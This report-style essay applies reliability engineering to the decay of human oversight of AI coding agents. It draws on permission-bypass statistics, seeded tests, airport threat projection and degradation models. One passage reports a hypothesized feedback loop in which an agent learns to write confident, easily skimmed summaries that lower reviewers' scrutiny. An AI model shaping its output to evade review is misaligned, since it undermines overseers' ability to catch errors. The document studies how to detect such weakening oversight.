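In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such decisions tend to reduce safety. He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, people have more work than they can manage, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary. People feel cost and effort every day but often can't see where accidents begin.

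Extra layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice, because relaxing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. A developer might stop checking an agent's commands, expecting automated tests to catch any damage, while a colleague removes slow tests, expecting developers to check every command. Each decision would be reasonable if the other protection stayed in place.

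In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people come to accept warning signs, a process she called the *normalization of deviance*. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found erosion on one seal, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and over time they accepted more of it. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan emphasised that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so stricter enforcement of them might not have saved the crew.

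Claude Code users have loosened their permission settings, which fits Rasmussen's account. They can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

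Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of all users have such broad rules.

A developer who creates an allow-rule by clicking "don't ask again" at the end of a long day will be rested the next morning, but the rule will remain. The rule also lowers the probability of detection in a single step. If a developer catches 80% of the harmful commands they review, and a rule then lets 30% of harmful commands skip review, the developer catches 56% of the total (80% of the remaining 70%). Seeded tests placed among the remaining prompts would still give a score of 80%, so an organisation also has to count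 the commands that bypass the reviewer.

A forecast based on the June trend would soon have been wrong. At one percentage point a week, every user would have a rule within about a year, so growth had to slow. A single product decision can also matter more than months of gradual drift. The August switch to auto mode suspended many of the rules for users who accepted it, because auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

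Loosening a rule doesn't always make an accident more likely. Bypassing permission checks is reasonable on a disposable machine with no passwords or valuable data, and Anthropic's figures don't separate this from work on a live system. But Anthropic writes that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Unlike lost skill, loosened rules leave a record in settings files, and an organisation could review them or make each one expire after a few months.

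### Paying people to look for rare errors

A skilled reviewer with well-designed rules may still have little reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that as AI errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people looking for them.

Suppose an employer can see only whether each finished document is correct, and pays a bonus for each correct one. A reviewer who accepts everything earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking raises the reviewer's expected pay only when the AI is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if:

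bonus × AI error rate × chance of catching an error ≥ cost of checking

If a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents and always finds any error, the bonus has to be at least $5 per document at an error rate of 10%, $50 at 1%, and $500 at 0.1%. Nearly all of this money rewards the reviewer for documents the AI got right on its own.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1 divided by the error rate. More complicated schemes based on accuracy might slow the growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks of ordinary work have the same problem, because the document checked will usually be correct whether or not anyone reviewed it.

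Their solution is seeded tests, in which the employer plants errors in a known share of the work and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 2% of documents contain a planted error and the bonus is $25, the reviewer earns an average of 50 cents from the employer for each document checked, however rarely the AI fails. This works only if the reviewer can't tell in advance which documents contain planted errors, since otherwise they could check only those.

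The paradox also depends on what the employer can observe. If the employer can confirm who caught each real error, it could pay a bounty only for those catches. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $500 bounty would cost an average of 50 cents per document. But the reviewer might go through a thousand documents between payments, and many people wouldn't be motivated by such an uncertain reward.

In the model, reviewers care only about pay and effort. Many people also care about their patients or their reputation, and a developer guarding their own database would be hurt by any damage to it. The paradox therefore applies best to hired reviewers who bear little of the damage. Wharton's article argues that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. This seems plausible but needs to be tested by experiment. The article adds that a rational employer might respond by delaying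 better AI, doing without review, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Unlike wear, a decline caused by incentives may be quick to reverse. If reviewers have kept their skills, the employer could restore their detection probability within days by offering a better bonus. A remaining-life forecast fitted to the earlier decline would then be useless.

### When checking less makes sense

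People often check less for good reasons. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users described checking important work more closely than trivial work and relaxing after the AI had done well several times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

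A run of good results justifies less checking only if the user would have noticed bad ones. In a second experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that caused no visible failure, and remained confident. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of tasks, and half of those errors are visible. After an update, it still makes errors in 10% of tasks, but only one in ten of those errors is visible. The user sees failures fall from 5% to 1% of tasks and concludes that the AI has improved fivefold, even though silent errors have risen from 5% to 9%.

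*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the effects of such misjudgements. Whether a more capable AI improves the combined result depends partly on how accurately workers perceive its capability, because their perception determines their effort. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better AI can even make the combined result worse, because people stop trying. Before asking its reviewers to check less, an organisation should therefore measure the AI's error rate by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of its work.

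It also matters which items people stop checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI gives a confident prediction. The best policy in their study automated those cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Reducing human checks in this way is easier to defend than a general loss of interest, provided the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

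An organisation could distinguish reduced effort from lost ability by comparing two kinds of test. In an announced test, reviewers know that a batch contains errors and earn a reward for finding them, so the result shows roughly how well they can perform. Seeded tests in ordinary work measure their usual performance. If a reviewer's score on seeded tests falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the announced score stays at 0.9, the reviewer is probably making less effort or has stopped expecting errors. If both scores fall on equally difficult items, the reviewer has probably lost skill.

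The AI's measured error rate then helps to show whether the reduced effort was sensible. In this example, the reviewer's miss rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. No more harmful errors get through than before if the AI now makes half as many in the same amount of work, but twice as many get through if its error rate hasn't changed.

A reduction in checking that passes this test saves time now, but reviewers may lose the practice they would need if the AI failed or the organisation had to work without it. Neither the reviewer's bonus nor this month's error rate reflects that risk. An organisation that expects its reviewers to take over therefore has to provide more practice than current errors justify, such as a few hours a month of work without AI. An organisation that would never ask them to take over can let their manual skill decline, as long as they can still recognise the errors it relies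 on them to catch.

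## Early signs that oversight is weakening

Reviewers can become less effective because of tiredness, lack of practice, looser rules or poor incentives, and employers want to detect the decline before a harmful action gets through. The technician in the pump example gets this kind of warning from vibration readings, which start to climb weeks before the bearing seizes. Review software also records measurements, such as how long reviewers take and how often they refuse an action, but most of these can change for reasons unrelated to how well people review.

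### The P–F curve

Engineers plot the decline of a part as a *P–F curve*, a graph of its condition over time. eMaint's *What Is a P-F Curve?* traces the curve to Nowlan and Heap's 1978 airline study. P, for potential failure, is the point when someone can first detect the decline. F, for functional failure, is the point when the part falls below the failure threshold, the standard its user needs. The time between them is the *P–F interval*, or warning interval. ReliaSoft's *On-Condition Maintenance Using P-F Interval or Failure Detection Threshold (FDT)* lists vibration, cracks, noise and particles in the oil among the signs engineers look for.

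Suppose a healthy bearing vibrates at 3 millimetres per second, and the reading rises by 0.2 a week once pits form. It reaches the plant's limit of 7 after 20 weeks. Healthy readings also vary a little, so the technician can't be sure of a rise until the reading reaches 3.6, three weeks in. That leaves a warning interval of 17 weeks. A technician who checks only every four weeks may notice the rise with as few as 13 weeks left. Maintworld's *Maximizing the P-F Interval Through Condition-Based Maintenance* explains that the time left after the latest inspection has to be long enough to plan and carry out the repair.

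P depends on the instrument as well as the bearing. A sensor that could reliably detect a rise to 3.2 would add two weeks of warning. F depends on the job, which is why MRO Magazine calls it a moving point. For reviewers, F moves whenever the number of actions changes or the share that is harmful does.

The warning interval for reviewers also depends on what is weakening their oversight. Busy airport screeners can start to miss more threats after only ten minutes, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security. A monthly report is too infrequent to warn of that, so limiting session length would probably help more. Reviewers lose skill over months, which leaves time to arrange practice. A broad allow-rule gives no warning because it takes effect at once.

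A precursor signal has to pass three tests to be useful:

- it changes early enough for someone to act before performance crosses the failure threshold;
- it follows the real decline, so that it gets worse when the detection probability does;
- it has few other causes.

Vibration does well on all three for a bearing, though a loose bolt can also make a pump shake.

### Signals in the review log

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for missed seeded tests, shorter reviews, fewer disagreements with the agent and fewer requests for evidence. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues allows a partial check of several of these signals, because the researchers knew which pieces of the agent's code contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had one.

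Review time is available immediately, so it can serve as an early sign. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But someone who finds a defect then has to fix it and test the repair, so some of the extra time was a result of detection rather than a cause. Shorter reviews also may not mean weaker oversight, because in Lijo's model a reviewer who rightly trusts a better AI takes less time too.

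Mitchell and colleagues make a newer proposal, which is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They reason that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. That seems right for a reviewer who has given up completely, but a reviewer can also keep asking questions that aren't useful. In one of the experiment's tasks, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

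Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and they misread it in five of those. The experiment had two rounds, and participants saw their results after the first. The share of tasks with an extra check was about 92% in both rounds, while the share in which participants fixed the defect rose from 28% to 51%. An employer who only counted checks would have missed this improvement, and would presumably miss an equally large decline.

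Missed seeded tests come closest to measuring the detection probability directly. If the planted items are realistic, a fall in the score has few explanations other than worse detection. The score gives early warning only if the organisation acts before it reaches the failure threshold. For example, if oversight counts as failed below 0.8, the organisation could arrange practice when the score falls to 0.85. The main drawback is that one reviewer may see too few planted items to reveal a small decline in time.

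Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left it in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but mainly when compared with the same person's usual ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

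Eye tracking shows why such personal comparisons matter. The technician likewise compares a bearing with its own earlier readings. Across the whole group, successful tasks had fewer eye fixations per minute than failed ones, but among those sixteen people, the successful task had more on average than the same person's failed one. A manager who applied the group pattern to individuals would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Measures of heart rate and breathing didn't separate successes from failures.

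Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users and found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight. A short prompt could mean that someone wasn't thinking, or that they had specified the task efficiently. A long exchange with the agent could consist of little more than "this did not work, fix this". In the experiment, participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% of the time on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading. Software that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would have rated them less attentive on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

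These signals could still help an organisation decide when to look more closely. If a team's review times halve in a month, nothing is necessarily wrong, but the organisation has good reason to run seeded tests.

### What a falling override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of AI outputs or proposed actions that a reviewer rejects or changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a decline in disagreement could indicate growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. The difficulty is that the rate combines the AI's performance with the reviewer's:

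override rate = pd + (1 − p)f

Here p is the AI's error rate, d is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate. The first term represents errors the reviewer catches, and the rest represents good actions the reviewer refuses. The illustration below starts with an AI that errs in 10% of its actions and reviewers who catch 80% of those errors. It then changes either the AI or the reviewers, with f fixed at 1%.

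| Per 1,000 actions | At first | If the AI improves | If the reviewers decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Detection probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 16 | 17 |
| Good actions refused | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 8.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Errors let through | 20 | 4 | 83 |

The override rate falls to 2.6% in both cases, so nobody could tell from it alone which had happened. In one case, a fifth as many errors get through as before, and in the other, about four times as many do.

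The override rate becomes even less informative when harmful actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who goes from catching every harmful action to catching none lowers the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. With so few harmful actions, nearly all overrides are needless refusals, so the rate mostly measures how readily the reviewer objects.

The override rate can even rise as oversight gets worse. With 1 harmful command in 1,000, the developer in the earlier signal detection example has an override rate of about 16%. The rate falls to about 2% if the developer becomes more reluctant to object (a stricter criterion), and rises to about 31% if the developer gets worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones (a loss of sensitivity). The developer catches fewer harmful commands in both cases. A manager who watched only for falling overrides would notice the reluctance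 but would mistake the loss of ability for extra care.

A thorough audit of randomly chosen approved actions can show whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have declined. In the table's example, 200 approved actions would contain about one error if the AI had improved and about 17 if the reviewers had declined. The auditor must be better at finding errors than the reviewers, or at least have more time. When harmful actions are as rare as 1 in 1,000, a sample of 200 would probably contain none in either case, so seeded tests are more practical.

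Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that interventions fell at least partly because the agent improved.

The article doesn't give the starting success rate, so it's unclear how much of the 39% drop in interventions the rise in success explains. A rise from 30% to 60% would cut failures by 43%, roughly in line with that drop, but a rise from 10% to 20% would cut them by only 11%. A successful task can also include a harmful step that nobody noticed.

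### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The same study, published in February 2026, followed how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

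Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Newer users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is necessary. If so, an organisation that treated fewer manual approvals as an early sign of weakening oversight would flag its most skilled people.

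The figures are also consistent with a decline in oversight. People may switch to automatic approval because they are tired of prompts, and then interrupt mainly for their own convenience. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, which could include stopping a mistake. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical of the results than Anthropic, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

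Counting interruptions per turn can also hide how much goes unchecked, because one interruption in a long turn may cover a great many actions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Some of the change may come from differences between users rather than from experience. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would help show how much of the change comes from experience.

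The evidence is also ambiguous when judged by Mitchell and colleagues' idea that scrutiny should increase with complexity. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex work may well get too little review, but that would be a problem with how people have set up the oversight, not necessarily a sign that any reviewer has got worse.

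None of these figures measures detection. Researchers could test it more directly by planting test actions in automatically approved sessions and recording how often new and experienced users stop them. If experienced users stopped them more often, that would support Anthropic's interpretation.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have run such tests on human screeners for decades, and the idea is older. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about proposals to insert artificial signals among the real ones that radar monitors and industrial inspectors look for.

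The airport version is called *threat image projection*, and it supplied the fictional weapons in the study of longer screening sessions. The software typically adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records hits and misses, and European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level.

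In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect real performance. They analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of these tests. A score one standard deviation above average raised the odds of a catch by almost half, which corresponds to a rise in the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

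The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but a screener who scores 90% would probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. Screeners had a higher hit rate on projected images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues say real threats are harder to detect on average than projected ones.

One reason may be that some projected images look artificial. Researchers have long worried about this, and Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned a US government test of realism. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 images from an airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible situation, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe.

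The flaws seem to matter less than that figure suggests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a follow-up with 83 other screeners. Threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag or tray, but not measurably easier when they seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimated that without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

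Familiarity may be a bigger problem for tracking a decline. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over four years until it passed 90%. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport reported replacing at least 10% of them each year and up to 90% could have stayed in use. If people remember more of the test each year, their scores can stay level while their ability to find an unfamiliar threat gets worse. Scores near 100% also make it hard to tell good screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

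The system also lacked usable data on false alarms. It counted every bag that screeners rejected, but many of those had forbidden liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. A falling score could therefore mean either that screeners had lost ability or that they were applying a stricter criterion for rejecting a bag.

Planting threats also changes the job. At this airport, about one bag in 34 contained a fictional threat, far more than contained real ones. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert and give them feedback. The hit rate therefore comes from screeners who expect to see threats regularly, and it might drop if the airport stopped planting threats. The same would apply to a developer who saw one planted command in every 34 prompts.

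Finally, a monitoring system can break down unnoticed. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires airports to submit their projection results every month. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the government's audit office, the GAO, reports that nearly 14% of airports submitted none in 2013. Some of these airports had new X-ray machines with incompatible software, so TSA had switched the projection off for an extended period. TSA later began sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing data. A company that runs seeded tests on its reviewers needs a similar check that the tests still reach them.

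In 2017, TSA told GAO that it had analysed several months of threat projection results. It said that threat projection was effective for keeping screeners vigilant but did not provide enough information to help it design training. A low score may show that a screener needs help, but not what kind of help.

### When people know the score counts

Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could collect review times to schedule breaks and later use them to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hide their tiredness, which would make it harder to detect from the data.

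The same paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. A reviewer can meet a minimum review time by leaving the prompt open while doing something else, or raise a count of evidence requests by opening files without reading them. If a manager demands that the override rate rise from 2.6% to 5%, a reviewer can comply by refusing 24 more good actions in every 1,000, without catching any more errors.

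Seeded tests are harder to game, but reviewers may learn what planted items look like. Airport screeners have told researchers that they sometimes spot a projected threat because it looks artificial, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on these tests. A developer would also soon recognise planted database commands if the employer always used the same few.

The AI could also adapt to the measure. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on users' approvals, including careless ones, learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Review times and override rates would then fall even if the agent's work was no better. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as users show more signs of fatigue. They present this as a risk and have not shown that it happens in deployed agents.

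To reduce these problems, an organisation could use individual results only to offer a break, a change of task or more practice, and report everything else as team averages. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets for output volume and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the AI's work is approved. These changes would give people less reason to manipulate the measurements.

Keeping scores separate from pay conflicts with the proposal by Yin and colleagues to give reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. An employer could reconcile the two by paying for catches in one set of tests and using a second set, made by different people and with no money attached, to check that the paid scores still reflect real ability. Airports already do something similar with covert tests, which cover parts of the job that projected images can't, such as searching bags by hand. A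 TSA web page, *Covert Testing*, explains that when officers begin to catch a testing method consistently, the testers devise harder ones.

Covert tests also need checking. In 2015, TSA concluded that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated screeners' performance. It then hired an outside contractor to run independent tests for comparison. A company that reports on its own oversight of AI has a similar interest in good scores, so an outside tester would be worth the cost for its most dangerous systems.

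## Estimating the remaining useful life of oversight

A manager can see from falling test scores that a reviewer is getting worse, but not how long the reviewer will remain effective. In the pump example, the technician estimated ten weeks by extending a straight line from the latest vibration reading to the limit. Real readings vary around the line, so the bearing could fail well before or after that date. Engineers therefore forecast a range of dates and attach a probability to each.

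### A distribution instead of a date

Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, set out the standard approach. A *degradation path* is the course that a unit's condition follows over time. The unit fails at time T, when its path first reaches the failure threshold. Units that start out alike follow different paths, so T is random, and a model of the paths implies a probability distribution for T. The remaining useful life of a unit that is still working at time t₀ also has a distribution:

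chance of failing within s weeks = P(T ≤ t₀ + s, given that T > t₀ and given the readings so far)

This distribution changes with each new reading and with the choice of threshold. A reviewer's threshold moves whenever the volume of work or the AI's error rate changes, but the illustrations here use a fixed one.

### A reviewer with twenty weeks left

The most flexible of the common models is the *Wiener process*, which combines a steady trend with random movement in both directions:

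detection probability at week t = x₀ − μt + σB(t)

Here x₀ is the starting level, μ is the average loss per week, and σ is the volatility, which sets the size of the random movements. B(t) is random, with mean zero and standard deviation √t, so the random part grows more slowly than the trend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer's performance starts at 0.80 and falls by an average of 0.01 a week, with a volatility of 0.03 per square-root week. Oversight fails at 0.60. After four weeks the expected loss is 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.06, so the reviewer has a 25% chance of doing better than at the start. The expected loss doesn't match the standard deviation until week 9, when both are 0.09.

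For a Wiener process, the time of the first crossing follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian. If D is the distance to the threshold, here 0.20, then:

- mean life = D/μ = 0.20/0.01 = 20 weeks
- variance = Dσ²/μ³ = 0.20 × 0.0009/0.000001 = 180
- standard deviation = √180, or about 13 weeks

The chance of having failed by week t has two parts, where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations:

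Φ((μt − D)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μD/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + D)/(σ√t))

The first part is the chance that the reviewer is below 0.60 in week t. The second is the chance that the reviewer fell below 0.60 earlier and has since come back up.

| Week | Below 0.60 that week | Below 0.60 at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 12% |
| 12 | 22% | 31% |
| 20 | 50% | 62% |
| 40 | 85% | 92% |

A manager could use this estimate to schedule practice. To keep the chance of an earlier failure below 10%, practice would have to take place by week 7. By the mean failure time, week 20, 62% of such reviewers would already have failed. The mean is this late because a few reviewers last a very long time, while half have failed by about week 16.

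The manager couldn't tell any one reviewer when their oversight would fail, because the 90% range for the first drop below 0.60 runs from week 6 to week 46. The manager also couldn't assume that a reviewer who had dropped below 0.60 was still below it. A bearing that reaches its limit is replaced, but in week 20 about one reviewer in eight would have dropped below 0.60 and recovered without intervention.

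A reading in week 8 would improve the forecast. If the reviewer is then at 0.76, the mean remaining life is 16 weeks, with a standard deviation of 12. If the reviewer is at 0.68, the mean is 8 weeks and the standard deviation is 8.5, which is smaller than in the first case but larger than the mean. When a reviewer gets close to the threshold, the model can predict little more than that the reviewer will reach it soon.

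The formula also allows impossible detection probabilities above 1. Modelling the log-odds of detection avoids this, but a steady loss in log-odds is not a steady loss in probability.

### Damage that only grows

The *gamma process* describes damage that never reverses. *Online Bayesian prediction of remaining useful life for gamma degradation process* (Xu, 2022) defines it by three properties. Damage starts at zero. The damage in one period doesn't depend on the damage in any other. The damage added over a period of length t follows a gamma distribution, which has only positive values, with an average of αt/β and a variance of αt/β².

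The failure calculation is simpler than for the Wiener process because damage can't shrink, so a unit that reaches the threshold D never drops back below it. The chance that the unit has failed by week t is therefore the chance that its total damage at week t is at least D.

The *inverse Gaussian process* works the same way but draws each period's damage from an inverse Gaussian distribution, which also describes lifetimes under the Wiener process. Damage over a period t has mean μt and variance μ³t/λ, so a larger λ means a steadier path. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *From statistical modeling to AI-integrated inverse Gaussian process* that it can allow for occasional large losses better than the gamma process. They recommend the gamma and inverse Gaussian processes for wear and cumulative damage, and the Wiener process for changes that can reverse.

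Lost attention can recover, which rules out both damage-only processes. These models assign zero probability to a developer's detection probability rising from 0.65 on Friday afternoon to 0.80 on Monday morning. Attention is better suited to a sleep model such as the one in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), which treats an operator's alertness as a reservoir that refills during sleep. Attention can also recover without rest. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues started checking properly again after the AI cited a nonexistent article, though it isn't clear how long such renewed care lasts.

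The Wiener process isn't ideal for attention either. It allows improvement only by chance, whereas a night's sleep restores attention fairly predictably. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process might be a closer match, because it moves at random but is always pulled back towards a usual level. A reviewer whose attention followed it would have occasional bad days rather than a slow decline, much as in the model of load that fades overnight.

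The loss of skill through lack of practice looks like damage, but active work can restore the skill in the theoretical models of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) and *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), as it can in *The Institutional Window*. *Path Dependence* describes its equation for skill as "not an empirical claim about the exact form of human learning".

A damage-only process could describe skill between practice sessions, with each session starting a new path. It would still need a term for measurement error, because a plain gamma process can't accommodate any rise in scores. A seeded test contains few items, so a reviewer whose skill only falls will sometimes score higher than the month before. The tests may also serve as practice, especially if reviewers learn what they missed.

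Chen and Li (2026), in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis*, note that the Wiener process can approximate even damage that only grows, as long as the trend is strong compared with the noise. The process is therefore a reasonable first choice for modeling a reviewer's skill as well, if the skill declines steeply enough to stand out from the noise.

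### When the data are short

To see how much the choice of model matters, we can give all three the same average loss of 0.01 a week and the same volatility of 0.03.

| Model | Failed by week 8 | Failed by week 20 | Failed by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 12% | 62% | 92% |
| Gamma | 9% | 41% | 87% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 8% | 38% | 90% |

By week 20, the Wiener process gives a chance of failure about 1.5 times as high as the other two models do, because it produces the same volatility differently. Its volatility comes from both gains and losses, while the gamma process allows only losses and so needs sudden drops to be as volatile. Under the gamma process, the reviewer loses less than 0.001 in nearly two weeks out of three and more than 0.1 in about one week in 44, which seems an unlikely way to lose the ability to read code. If the volatility were only 0.005, all three models would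 give a life of about 20 weeks, give or take two.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. Suppose a reviewer has lost 0.10 in the first ten weeks, half the distance to the threshold. If the loss is linear, ten weeks remain. But retention curves usually flatten, so the loss might instead grow with the square root of time, in which case the reviewer would reach the threshold in week 40 and 30 weeks remain. Readings taken only at the start and in week 10 can't distinguish the two curves, because both fit them.

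More readings would help separate the curves, but they may not reveal which process is at work. In *LAST-RAG*, Park and Bae (2026) simulated paths from the Wiener and gamma families and tested whether ten existing selection methods could tell them apart. With the first 30% of each path visible, the methods were right between 47% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 70% visible, they did hardly any better. The simulated test was small, but real data can be just as hard to classify. In an example that Clark and colleagues reproduce, the three processes fit so similarly that there was no clear reason to prefer one.

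Park and Bae's own method adds a written description of the equipment and evidence from engineering literature, which a language model uses to narrow the choice of family. The method picked the right family 97% of the time from the first 30% of a path, though only 75% of the time from the first 70%. Its early success makes sense because someone who knows that the readings measure corrosion already knows that the damage won't heal. The equivalent for reviewers would be knowing whether a falling score comes from tiredness, lost skill or less effort, which a test score alone doesn't reveal.

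Clark and colleagues recommend a simpler approach for most engineering uses, the *general path model*, which fits a curve to each unit's data and treats departures from the curve as error. Such models work better with curved trends and changing conditions, so they would suit forgetting curves. But they can make a forecast look more certain than it is when the errors are large, which they probably would be for reviewers.

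### Reviewers who decline at different rates

Some reviewers decline faster than others. Engineers model such differences with *random effects*, which give each unit its own starting level or rate of decline, drawn from a distribution for the whole group. Chen and Li's model lets both vary and adds separate terms for random movement and measurement error. Zhuang and colleagues also describe models in which units decline at the same average rate, but some more erratically than others.

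These differences change the forecast for a group. Suppose half the reviewers lose 0.005 a week and half lose 0.015. Their average loss is 0.01, which implies a useful life of 20 weeks. But the slow group lasts 40 weeks on average and the fast group about 13, so the average life is nearly 27 weeks. A manager who planned around 27 weeks would act far too late for the fast group.

Some reviewers may not decline at all. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, three of the six experienced doctors got better. If the reviewer in the illustration gained 0.005 a week instead of losing 0.01, the chance of ever falling to 0.60 would be only 11%. Most such reviewers would never fail, so the group would have no mean life. The manager could still ask what share of reviewers will have failed by a certain week. Engineers often avoid this problem by assuming that every unit gets worse, as tyres do, but that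 assumption isn't safe for people.

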